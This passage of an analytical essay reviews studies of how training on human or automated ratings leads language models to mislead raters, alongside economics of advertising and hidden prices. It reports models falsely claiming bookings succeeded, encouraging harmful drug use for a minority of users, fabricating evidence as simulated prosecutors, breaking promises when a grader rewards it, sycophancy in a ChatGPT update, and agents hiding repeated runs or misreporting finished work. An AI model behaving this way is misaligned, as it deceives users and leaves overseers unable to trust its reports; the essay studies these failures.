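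The code offers a possible explanation. The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could learn what a good argument sounds like but could not check whether one was right. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of the story, less than a tenth of an average passage. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it classified 86 to 89% of the shortened stories as having too little information to answer the question. The policy could therefore do little except guess and argue well for its guess, and the reward model could not penalise it for guessing wrong.

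Chandna and colleagues consider these major bugs and complain that the original paper mentions neither. The complaint is slightly unfair about the reward model, because a table in the paper's appendix lists that model's inputs and the story is not among them. But most readers would miss this, and the table doesn't show that the policy was given a shortened story.

They then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They also rewrote the instructions and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. This suggests that the flat correctness in the original experiment came from its setup and is not a general result of RLHF.

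The researchers' ablation, a further run that undoes one change to isolate its effect, is harder to interpret. They kept the new model and instructions but took the story away from the reward model and shortened it again for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. However, what they call reward hacking, where the proxy reward rises while correctness falls, did not return. Missing information therefore cannot be its only cause, although their summary says it is. The newer model or the new instructions must have made a difference, but the researchers did not test which. The instructions also told the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match the story, so some protection against fabricated evidence may have remained.

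The ablation's definition of reward hacking is also narrower than Wen and colleagues' original claim that approval rises without a matching rise in correctness. A model whose accuracy stayed at chance while its arguments became more convincing would support that claim, but would not count as reward hacking in the ablation.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows how convincing the wrong answers in their rerun were. Better accuracy doesn't settle this, because in the worked example with a confident tone, correctness also rose to 72% while the false positive rate doubled. If the rerun's false positive rate had risen to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment, about 20% of all answers would have been both wrong and accepted, compared with about 35% after the original training. People would still have been worse at spotting errors, but far fewer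 answers would have been wrong.

The programming result is more reliable, though the experiment had flaws. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they exceeded the policy's input limit, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect.

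### What the dispute leaves standing

Both sides accept the general risk. Chandna and colleagues write that optimising for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and that deployed systems trained on user feedback have already done so. They question how often ordinary training on annotators' ratings has this effect, and they think the original experiment greatly inflated it.

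In a reply that accompanied one version of the critique, Wen's group said that the flaws in the reward model were part of the design. They argued that a real rater with little time cannot check a long article either, and that earlier research on supervising AI had withheld passages from judges for the same reason. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They stand by the word "unintended" because they neither instructed the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception, though they grant that intention comes in degrees.

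The reply makes a better case for the blind reward model than for the shortened story. People approve summaries of documents they haven't read, and a reward model without the document imitates them reasonably well. But a rater's lack of time is no reason to hide the document from the model that has to answer, since a developer would normally want that model to read it. The critics add that the judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

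So the original reading experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. When a model usually lacks the information to answer and its reward cannot depend on the truth, training produces arguments that mislead people much more often, even people who can read the passage. Such cases also occur in ordinary use, because people ask chatbots many questions that neither the person nor the chatbot can settle. The experiment does not show that the same happens when the model has the information it needs. The programming experiment comes closer to showing this, because the model could read most of the problems in full and still learned to pass simple tests more often than it learned to solve the problem.

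### A model that knows and a rater who cannot check

The rerun restored the story to both the policy and the reward model, so it cannot show what happens when the policy has the facts and only the rater lacks them. A customer dealing with a salesperson is usually in the rater's position, and *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this situation. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

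In their simulated shop, a user who can see only prices asks an AI assistant for a product with a particular feature, such as a high screen resolution. The researchers set the assistant's record of the cheapest product to list the feature as present, list it as absent, or leave it unspecified. They compared models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The figures below show the share of Llama-3-8b's replies that claimed the product had the feature.

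| What the assistant's records showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to the dispute over the reading experiment. The model made the false claim in two thirds of cases even though it had the correct information, so the effect can occur without ignorance on the model's part, and a rater's ignorance may be enough to cause it.

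The assistant's claim about a product is a cue for the user, and we can calculate from the table how training changed that cue. If only one product in each pair has the feature, and the assistant's claims about the two are independent, then before RLHF the claims distinguished between the products in 79% of pairs and pointed to the right one in 98% of those. After RLHF they distinguished between the products in only 33% of pairs, with a validity of 95%. A user who relied on the claims, and guessed when they didn't help, would have chosen correctly 88% of the time before RLHF and 65% afterwards. Nearly all of the loss comes from the lower discrimination rate, as the theory of reweighted policies predicts. A user could fail to notice that the assistant now distinguished between products less often, because it was still usually right when it did.

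Liang and colleagues also asked whether the model had lost track of the facts or merely stopped reporting them. They estimated its belief, p, from the probability it gave to a statement when answering a multiple-choice question, and recorded its explicit claim, y, as 1 for true and 0 for false. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An honest model scores close to 0, and so does a systematic liar, whose claims also depend on its beliefs. A model that makes its claims regardless of belief scores close to 1. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's beliefs had not become much less accurate, but that its claims depended on them less.

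The training raised satisfaction as intended, with more than 80% of replies earning the top rating afterwards, a 48% increase. Paltering, which means using literally true statements to create a false impression, also became more common. For example, a reply might praise an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The researchers estimated that a reply containing paltering reduced the value of the user's purchase by nearly twice as much after RLHF as before.

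The category labels are less reliable than the figures for false claims. Another language model assigned them, and although it matched the majority of human judges in 70 to 90% of cases, the judges agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. Outside the shopping scenario, on a broader set of requests and on political questions, the four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues tracked rose by only about 4 to 10%. The shopping scenario was close to a worst case, because the user could not check the answer and wanted a particular one.

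*RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, provided the trained models. It also reports that models served users better when evaluators saw a simulation of what happened next before rating. This again suggests that the results depended on what the rater could check.

Put together, the experiments differ mainly in who had access to the truth:

| Experiment | Could the policy work out the answer? | Could the reward depend on the truth? | After training |
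|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Rarely | No | Correctness flat, false positive rate up about 24 points |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Sometimes | Partly, through two easy tests | Correctness almost flat, false positive rate up 18 points |
| Chandna and colleagues, full rerun | Yes | Yes | Accuracy up from 49% to 72%, no human ratings |
| Liang and colleagues, feature absent | Yes | No | False claims up from 12% to 68% |

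Correctness improved substantially only in the rerun, where the reward could depend on the truth. Four rows that also differ in model, task and method are not enough to establish a general rule, but they are consistent with the theoretical point that training on ratings favours correct answers only where raters can check them.

### Simulated customers and juries

Two newer studies replaced the rater with a simulated audience, which makes training cheap but leaves open whether people would respond in the same way. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Misconduct rose in most cases, sometimes by large percentages. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with one model, a reported increase of 188.6%, but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the other.

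El and Zou also had people compare one trained model's sales pitches with those of the original model. The participants preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so what it learned from simulated customers did carry over to real ones. Misrepresentation in its pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, which is too little to account for much of the extra approval. Most of the gain must have come from other changes in the writing.

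Stronger pressure had much worse results in a simulated courtroom. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of more than 1,200 trials at London's Old Bailey. A small model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and was rewarded for raising a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. When the juror started out 10% convinced, training doubled or nearly doubled the shift in belief, and fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutor fabricated less when the juror started out undecided.

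Training strengthened whatever tactics won convictions, whether or not they were honest. Wei and colleagues compared 42 tactics across 8,800 simulated trials and found that misrepresentation, fabrication and pressure on the juror were among those most strongly associated with a conviction. Logical argument was also associated with conviction, but a prosecutor confined to the evidence has fewer tactics available.

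The juror was a language model that could recognise many of these fabrications. Wei and colleagues counted the false claims by having the same model check the arguments against the evidence. The juror's task didn't require this check. Human raters may behave similarly when they are asked to choose the better answer but not to look anything up.

Unlike the shop assistant, the prosecutor seemed to get worse at recognising false claims. When the researchers showed it fabricated claims and asked whether they were true, later versions accepted more of them than earlier versions did, especially when asked in the middle of a trial. Some of its fabrications may therefore be errors rather than deception. But after extra training made it almost perfect at recognising fabrications, it still used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before. A model that can recognise a claim as false can still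 make that claim if the reward favours doing so.

### Users who can be exploited

All these experiments treat raters as a group with shared weaknesses, but a model trained on user feedback can also learn which users have which weaknesses. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3, then repeatedly had it talk to simulated users and trained it on their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

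In one of the four settings, the assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking system returns an error. The user cannot see the error and tends to give a thumbs-down when told about it. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it acted as if it had not yet tried to book, or asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. This closely resembles the theoretical case of the agent that hides error messages from its log, but here the behaviour emerged in a language model that initially reported the errors.

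In another setting, users talk to a therapy chatbot about something harmful they want to do, such as taking drugs again. Some give a thumbs-up if the chatbot encourages them. These users recognise the encouragement and like it, so they are not misjudging a cue. They approve of a response that goes against their own interests, and fact-checking would not correct that.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable" in this way, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and continued to advise everyone else properly. It told the two groups apart by the character descriptions at the start of each conversation. These suggested that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed those hints.

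For heuristics research, this means a single model can be a benign environment for most users and a hostile one for a few. Cue validity averaged across all users would barely reflect the difference. A small sample of conversations could easily miss it too. If 2% of users are gameable, a tester who looked at 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of finding no gameable user among them. The model trained with that percentage of gameable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

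When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data before each round, the booking assistant stopped falsely reporting success but became more likely to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as misconduct. Adding ordinary safety data barely reduced the harmful advice in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

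Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users. A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. Users, however, reveal a lot about themselves in their questions. Some annotators also write the prompts, and they can reveal information about themselves in the same way.

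The study's obvious weakness is that another language model played the users, following instructions about what to reward. The researchers acknowledge that one setting, in which users who try something harmful have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback. That assumption seems modest, but the experiment cannot show how large the minority is or how strongly its ratings would influence a commercial model.

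### Models that follow what they believe about the grader

The simplest account of these results is that training strengthens whatever behavior earned approval, which doesn't require the model to represent who is judging it. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its judge wants and providing it. Such a model would adapt to a new judge without further training, much as a Level-2 player picks a best reply to the opponent it expects.

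*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The versions were saved at different points in a long reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Observing the model's ordinary behaviour would not have been enough, because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader act alike whenever the same behaviour satisfies both users and grader.

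So they changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses a given style, the measure is

logit R(grader prefers it, users do not) − logit R(users prefer it, grader does not)

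where logit R is the log-odds of R. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the value rose between the early and late versions whenever the grader was one of the two parties, whether the other was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. It changed comparatively little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on some of the task sets and uncertain on others.

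A test of honesty produced a larger difference. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could finish the task only by using it. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version broke its promise 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. On the scale above, the gap between the two conditions grew from 0.7 to 4.2.

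The 87% was close to how often the late version broke its promise before the researchers changed its beliefs, whereas believing that the grader valued honesty made it behave much better. This is less alarming than if the model had turned dishonest on request, but it also means that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for the trend. They also compared an open-weight OpenAI model with a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The cheating version responded more than twice as strongly to beliefs about the grader.

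All these tests used an automated code grader as the judge, so they don't show that models learn to anticipate human raters. Code graders are consistent and reward a few specific things, which may make them easier to model than people. If models did develop the same tendency towards people, raters would face something closer to Sterelny's liar, because a policy with beliefs about its raters could find cues that no one had yet rewarded.

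## What deployed systems show

Companies usually change several things at once when they update a commercial chatbot, so it is hard to tell which change altered its behaviour. But the people who rate it are real users asking their own questions, unlike the simulated users in some of the training experiments. The best-documented case is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released and withdrew within a week in April 2025.

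### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that the new version agreed with them on all kinds of prompts. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported that it did so even when an assistant should have pushed back. OpenAI later wrote that the new version had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

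OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), is more detailed but also more cautious. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

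Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes that are harmless separately could do damage together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when a user is wrong, the primary signal scores an agreeing answer 1 point below a correction, while the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the total weight, corrections lead by 0.1. Raising that weight to 33% leaves corrections just ahead, but raising it again to 36% puts agreement ahead. At 40%, agreement leads by 0.2. With β at 2, a policy that started out agreeing with a false belief 30% of the time would end at 26% with the original weights and 39% with the thumbs signal's weight at 40%.

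OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings, choices between answers and usage. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, worried about its tone and style, and some thought it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the model despite the testers' unease because the users who tried it liked it.

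Users' approval therefore affected the update twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release it. The A/B test mainly measured how pleased users were, so it was a poor safeguard against a model that pleased them too much.

User feedback is a plausible cause of the sycophancy, but OpenAI has not shown that it was the main one. The company wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. MacStories mentions another possible cause, a change in the system prompt. OpenAI's quick fix on Sunday night shows that a different prompt could reduce the behaviour, which is weak evidence that the old prompt had caused it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discusses the episode under a definition of sycophancy as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators", but outsiders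 who can confirm the behaviour cannot confirm that this was its cause.

OpenAI could settle much of this by retraining the model without each change in turn and measuring how often each version endorses false beliefs under the old and new system prompts. Neither account includes such a comparison or any measured rate of sycophancy.

User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the model's sycophancy over the weekend. Sycophancy is usually hard to detect from a single reply, but it became clear once people publicly collected examples of the model endorsing one doubtful idea after another.

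### How much style moves a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public voting site where visitors compare two models without seeing their names. According to Contrary Research, it began in 2023 as a side project at Berkeley and within two years had hosted millions of comparisons across more than 400 models. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to want votes as well as correct answers.

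In 2024 the operators, then known as LMSYS, tried to separate style from content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features of the answers to the formula: length, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The log-odds that model A beats model B become

(s_A − s_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

where s is a model's score after the adjustment, z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. LMSYS measured each difference relative to the two answers' total, so that 20 extra tokens count for much more in a short answer than in a long one, and then put the four features on a common scale.

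Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249. Lists, headers and bold text had weights of 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. If two models are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit advantage in length wins 56% of votes, while a one-unit advantage in lists wins 51%. The adjustment changed some ranks considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
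| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top model stayed first after the ranking was adjusted for style, so style was not the only way to win votes. But two small, cheap models that had shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell well behind it. Adjusting for formatting moved GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus further than adjusting for length did, even though formatting had smaller weights, because a feature's effect on the ranking depends on how differently the models use it as well as on how much voters like it.

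LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational. A longer answer may win votes because it includes reasoning that also made it more accurate. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the features, and Arena, as the site is now called, similarly warns that positive answers may also be better ones. To separate the effect of style from that of quality, the operators could randomly show visitors a plain or decorated version of the same content, and have experts check the content for errors. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials.

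Evidence also suggests that users' choices respond to substance. In a draft paper modeling demand for language models, the economist Caoui estimates that improvements in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's welfare gain, and 71% for coding. The rest of the gain may not all come from style.

### Choosing a model by its votes

In April 2025 Meta announced its model Llama 4 Maverick with a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score came from an experimental chat version that Meta had customised for human preference, not from the version people could download. The experimental version tended to write long, chatty answers with many emojis. After complaints, Chatbot Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests with other models and said Meta should have been clearer about the customisation. They then tested the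 released version, which came 32nd.

The style adjustment lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting explain little of the gap between the two versions. Tone may explain much of the rest, but the experimental version may also have given better answers to the kinds of questions visitors ask. If experts graded both versions' answers to the same questions without knowing which was which, they could tell how much of the advantage came from better answers.

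Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. Arena let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the one they chose. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When they trained a model on Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from Arena, more than doubled.

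The operators replied that private testing was open to all developers and helped them learn what the community preferred. They disputed some of the paper's figures and objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge, so a better score there does not necessarily mean more votes from visitors. They also argued that luck in private testing matters little, because a released model keeps collecting new votes.

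This last reply is right about luck. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, with 3,000 votes each against evenly matched opponents. By chance alone, the top scorer will appear about 13 points better than it is, and fresh votes will remove that advantage. But if the variants differ in how well they attract votes, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the top scorer will be about 38 points better than average at winning votes, with only about 4 points of luck on top. Fresh votes will not remove those 38 points, which are enough to win about 55% of contests against the average variant. Votes alone cannot show whether the points come from more accurate answers or from a style that visitors like.

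When a company tests several candidates privately and publishes the winner, it is doing best-of-N selection with the public in place of a reward model. Employees choose the winner and no training algorithm is involved, but the result still favours whichever cues voters use. A company could therefore exploit raters' heuristics without ever training on human ratings. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 was a milder case, because the company had only one candidate to accept or reject and let users' approval decide.

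### Sycophancy and false reports in the system cards of 2026

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. By 2026 Anthropic was reporting such measurements in its system cards, which are developers' published documents on a model's safety and abilities. In its June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as markedly improved compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A model that objects to everything is as uninformative as one that agrees with everything, so a useful measurement would count how often a model endorses users' correct beliefs as well as their false ones.

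False reports of finished work are a more direct test of the theory about raters who see only part of what happened, since users often read a coding model's summary without reading the code. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's June card for those models, in which 4.6% of summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

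If 4.6% of summaries are dishonest and the errors are independent, someone who reads 20 summaries in a working week has a 61% chance of meeting at least one dishonest one. The same June card describes failures in Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that the company found six recurring patterns in 886 internal sessions, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. A confident summary is a better cue than it was with Sonnet 4.6, but users may check summaries less often if they are usually true.

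The fall in false reports does not by itself show that training has made the models more honest. If an older model fails at 40% of its tasks and a newer one at 10%, and each reports half of its failures as successes, false reports fall from 20% of tasks to 5% even though both models are equally likely to misreport a failure. The share of failed tasks that a model reports as successes is a better measure of honesty. False reports may also have fallen because developers trained the models for the particular test, which evaluators could check with tasks unlike those the developers use.

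Other measurements in the September card point the other way. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often followed system prompts that told it to assert claims it knew were false, if it judged them fairly harmless. When answering factual questions from memory, it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Training on raters who dislike "I don't know" could produce this pattern, but so could an automatic reward that credits right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones. A developer could distinguish the two by training otherwise identical models with each reward and comparing how often they decline.

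### First impressions and expert checks

Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on how well US adults can spot pictures made by AI. They recognised about 71% of those from Midjourney's early models, but with models released since 2025 the figure was only 54%. Whatever cues people relied on have become much less useful. Developers may have adapted the images to viewers' judgement, but a developer who only wanted realistic pictures would also have removed the telltale flaws. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare how often AI images and real photographs contain the features that viewers associate with real photographs. If the rates are similar, realism is a sufficient explanation. If AI images have those features more often, as the profiles selected to look human probably did, selection for viewers'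 approval is more likely.

Research reports written by AI are harder to judge at a glance. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a method for training language models that would match the gains from a recent paper neither had seen. After an adjustment for speed, the better attempt achieved 15% of those gains. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and their private reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own.

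The reports also described their methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the methods drew on. Owen and Bye write that these descriptions were not directly untrue. This resembles the paltering that became more common after RLHF in the simulated shop. A reader who takes technical detail as a sign of a real advance would be misled, and Epoch's researchers had to check every result. Owen and Bye leave open whether the inflated scores came from intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Human ratings may have contributed little to the inflation, because a model trained on automatic scores could also learn to repeat runs until the number looked good. An explanation based on raters' cues would be less likely if a model inflated its results equally whether it expected a person or a program to judge them.

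Epoch has also graded AI on its own employees' work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Staff marked the output against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of these criteria. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who skimmed the report without checking the settings would have taken this mistake for an interesting result.

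In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported the next round's results in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two leading models are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

The index combines benchmark scores and does not measure approval, so the gap is not between what raters like and what experts find correct. It therefore does not show that Astra's training favoured a good impression over good work. The two developers' previous models were also close on the index, but hand grading found no such gap between them. If the companies had a lasting difference in how they use human ratings, it should have shown up in October too.

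Several other causes are at least as likely. Models with similar totals on the index can have different strengths. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three on software. Epoch's choice of tasks may also have suited Fable. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they rated it poorly at software engineering. One model may also match the house style of Epoch's graders better than the other.

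The 17-point gap between the two models could be due to chance, despite its size. Suppose the November averages covered five categories of work, as the October ones did, and the difference between the models varied across categories with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average difference would then have a standard error of about 9 points, and a 17-point gap would be suggestive but far from conclusive evidence of a real difference.

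Epoch could test the approval explanation by having two groups rate the same work without knowing which model produced it. One group would have a few minutes and no means of checking the work, and the other would have the time and knowledge to apply the full criteria. If the hurried group rated Astra's work as highly as Fable's and only the experts rated it lower, Astra's advantage would lie in features that win quick approval. If both groups rated it lower by a similar amount, Fable would be better at Epoch's kind of work.

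## What advertising and fraud show about exploited heuristics

Sellers and swindlers studied the cues people rely on long before anyone trained a language model on ratings, so markets provide a longer record of what happens when somebody can profit from a heuristic. In his Quillette review, Stanovich uses the advertising industry, which he sizes at $350 billion a year, as an example of agents who turn an environment hostile. Markets also show what limits the damage, since most people who buy bread or a kettle get roughly what they expected.

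### Why somebody takes up any profitable weakness

In their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller extended the word "phishing" beyond internet fraud. They define it, as quoted in Strether's *Angling for Dollars* (2015), as getting people to do things that serve the phisher's interests and not their own, whether or not it is illegal.

Akerlof and Shiller start their argument at a supermarket checkout. Each arriving shopper joins the shortest queue, so the queues end up about the same length although nobody organised them. Investors similarly look for unusually profitable openings and take them until only ordinary profits are left. A weakness in buyers' judgement is one such opening, so if exploiting it pays better than other lines of business, somebody will exploit it. Akerlof and Shiller call the result a phishing equilibrium. In an interview with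 the IMF (2015), Akerlof said that free markets will supply bad choices as well as good ones, as long as there is a profit in it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misleading label costs £50,000 a year to run and earns an extra £2 from every buyer it deceives. The label is profitable once it deceives more than 25,000 buyers a year. If a scrupulous firm refuses to use it, a competitor can take the profit instead. A firm that chose the label by luck, without understanding why it works, will still grow faster than its rivals, and they will copy it. RLHF is similar in that training strengthens whatever earned approval, whether or not anyone understands why.

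Strether admires the book but complains that it never formally defines phishing and that some of its examples are sharp practice or ordinary folly. A review from the Independent Institute argues that economics rests on scarcity, not on equilibrium as the book claims. Cass Sunstein's criticism, which Strether quotes, seems more useful. He says it would be better to specify particular mechanisms and test them. *Phorced to phish*, a game-theoretic analysis, finds that a phishing equilibrium can sometimes benefit buyers. The checkout argument also doesn't predict when a weakness will be exploited. It implies only that somebody will eventually exploit it if doing so is profitable enough, so weaknesses that are too rare or too expensive to exploit could persist.

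Akerlof and Shiller also reject the idea that people's choices reveal what is good for them. Smokers willingly buy cigarettes but don't want the cancer that smoking can cause. Similarly, the simulated therapy users gave a thumbs-up to responses that encouraged them to take drugs, even though the drugs would harm them.

### Hidden prices that survive competition

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why an honest firm can fail to win customers by exposing a competitor's trick, even when there are many competitors and advertising is free.

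Their illustration is a hotel, which I adapt here only by adding a mixture of guests.

 

A room costs the hotel $100 to supply. Extras such as parking and phone calls cost it nothing, and it can charge at most $20 for them. Guests who think about the extras beforehand can avoid them by bringing a mobile phone or taking a taxi, an inconvenience equivalent to losing $10. Naive guests look only at the room rate. Competition keeps the hotel's profit at zero.

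1. The hotel sets a price for the extras. At $10 every guest buys them, and at $20 only the naive ones do. The higher price therefore brings in more money if over half the guests are naive.
2. Suppose 75% are naive. The hotel charges $20, keeps quiet about it, and earns an average of $15 per guest from extras. Competition forces it to pass this on, so the room rate falls to $85.
3. A rival offers rooms at $100 with free extras, and warns everybody about the first hotel's charges.
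4. Guests who understand the warning now know how to avoid those charges. They book the first hotel anyway, because it has become the better deal for them.

| | Hotel with hidden charges | Honest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Naive guest | $105, having expected $85 | $100 |
| Guest who avoids the extras | $95, including $10 of inconvenience | $100 |

The warning saves each newly informed guest $10, but it costs the first hotel money and brings the rival no business, so neither hotel has a reason to give it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. In general, sellers can keep hiding the price of an extra when the share of naive buyers exceeds e/p̄, where e is the cost of avoiding the extra and p̄ is the highest price a seller can charge for it. If only 40% of guests were naive, the hotel could do no better than openly charging $90 for the room and $10 for the extras, and everyone would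 pay $100.

Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that many buyers are naive in this sense. In a British survey, half the respondents said they had no information about what their own bank charged for common services. Only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although the ink costs ten times as much as the printer over its life. If all buyers reasoned well, hiding a price would backfire, because they would assume a hidden price was high.

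The subsidy in this model has no clear counterpart among chatbots, since users who see through flattery get no discount at the expense of those who don't. But in both markets, companies compete on what buyers compare. Hotels compete on the room rate because guests look at it. If users choose between chatbots on tone and apparent thoroughness, competition will improve those features and may do little to reduce errors that users don't notice.

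### What advertising and interface design can achieve

The recognition heuristic helps a shopper if good products tend to become well known. Advertisers can buy recognition, which weakens the link between recognition and quality. In an experiment that Wayne Hoyer and Steven Brown published in 1990, people chose between brands of peanut butter over several trials. Those who recognised one of the brands mostly relied on recognition and tried fewer brands. People who recognised none ended up choosing the best peanut butter more often.

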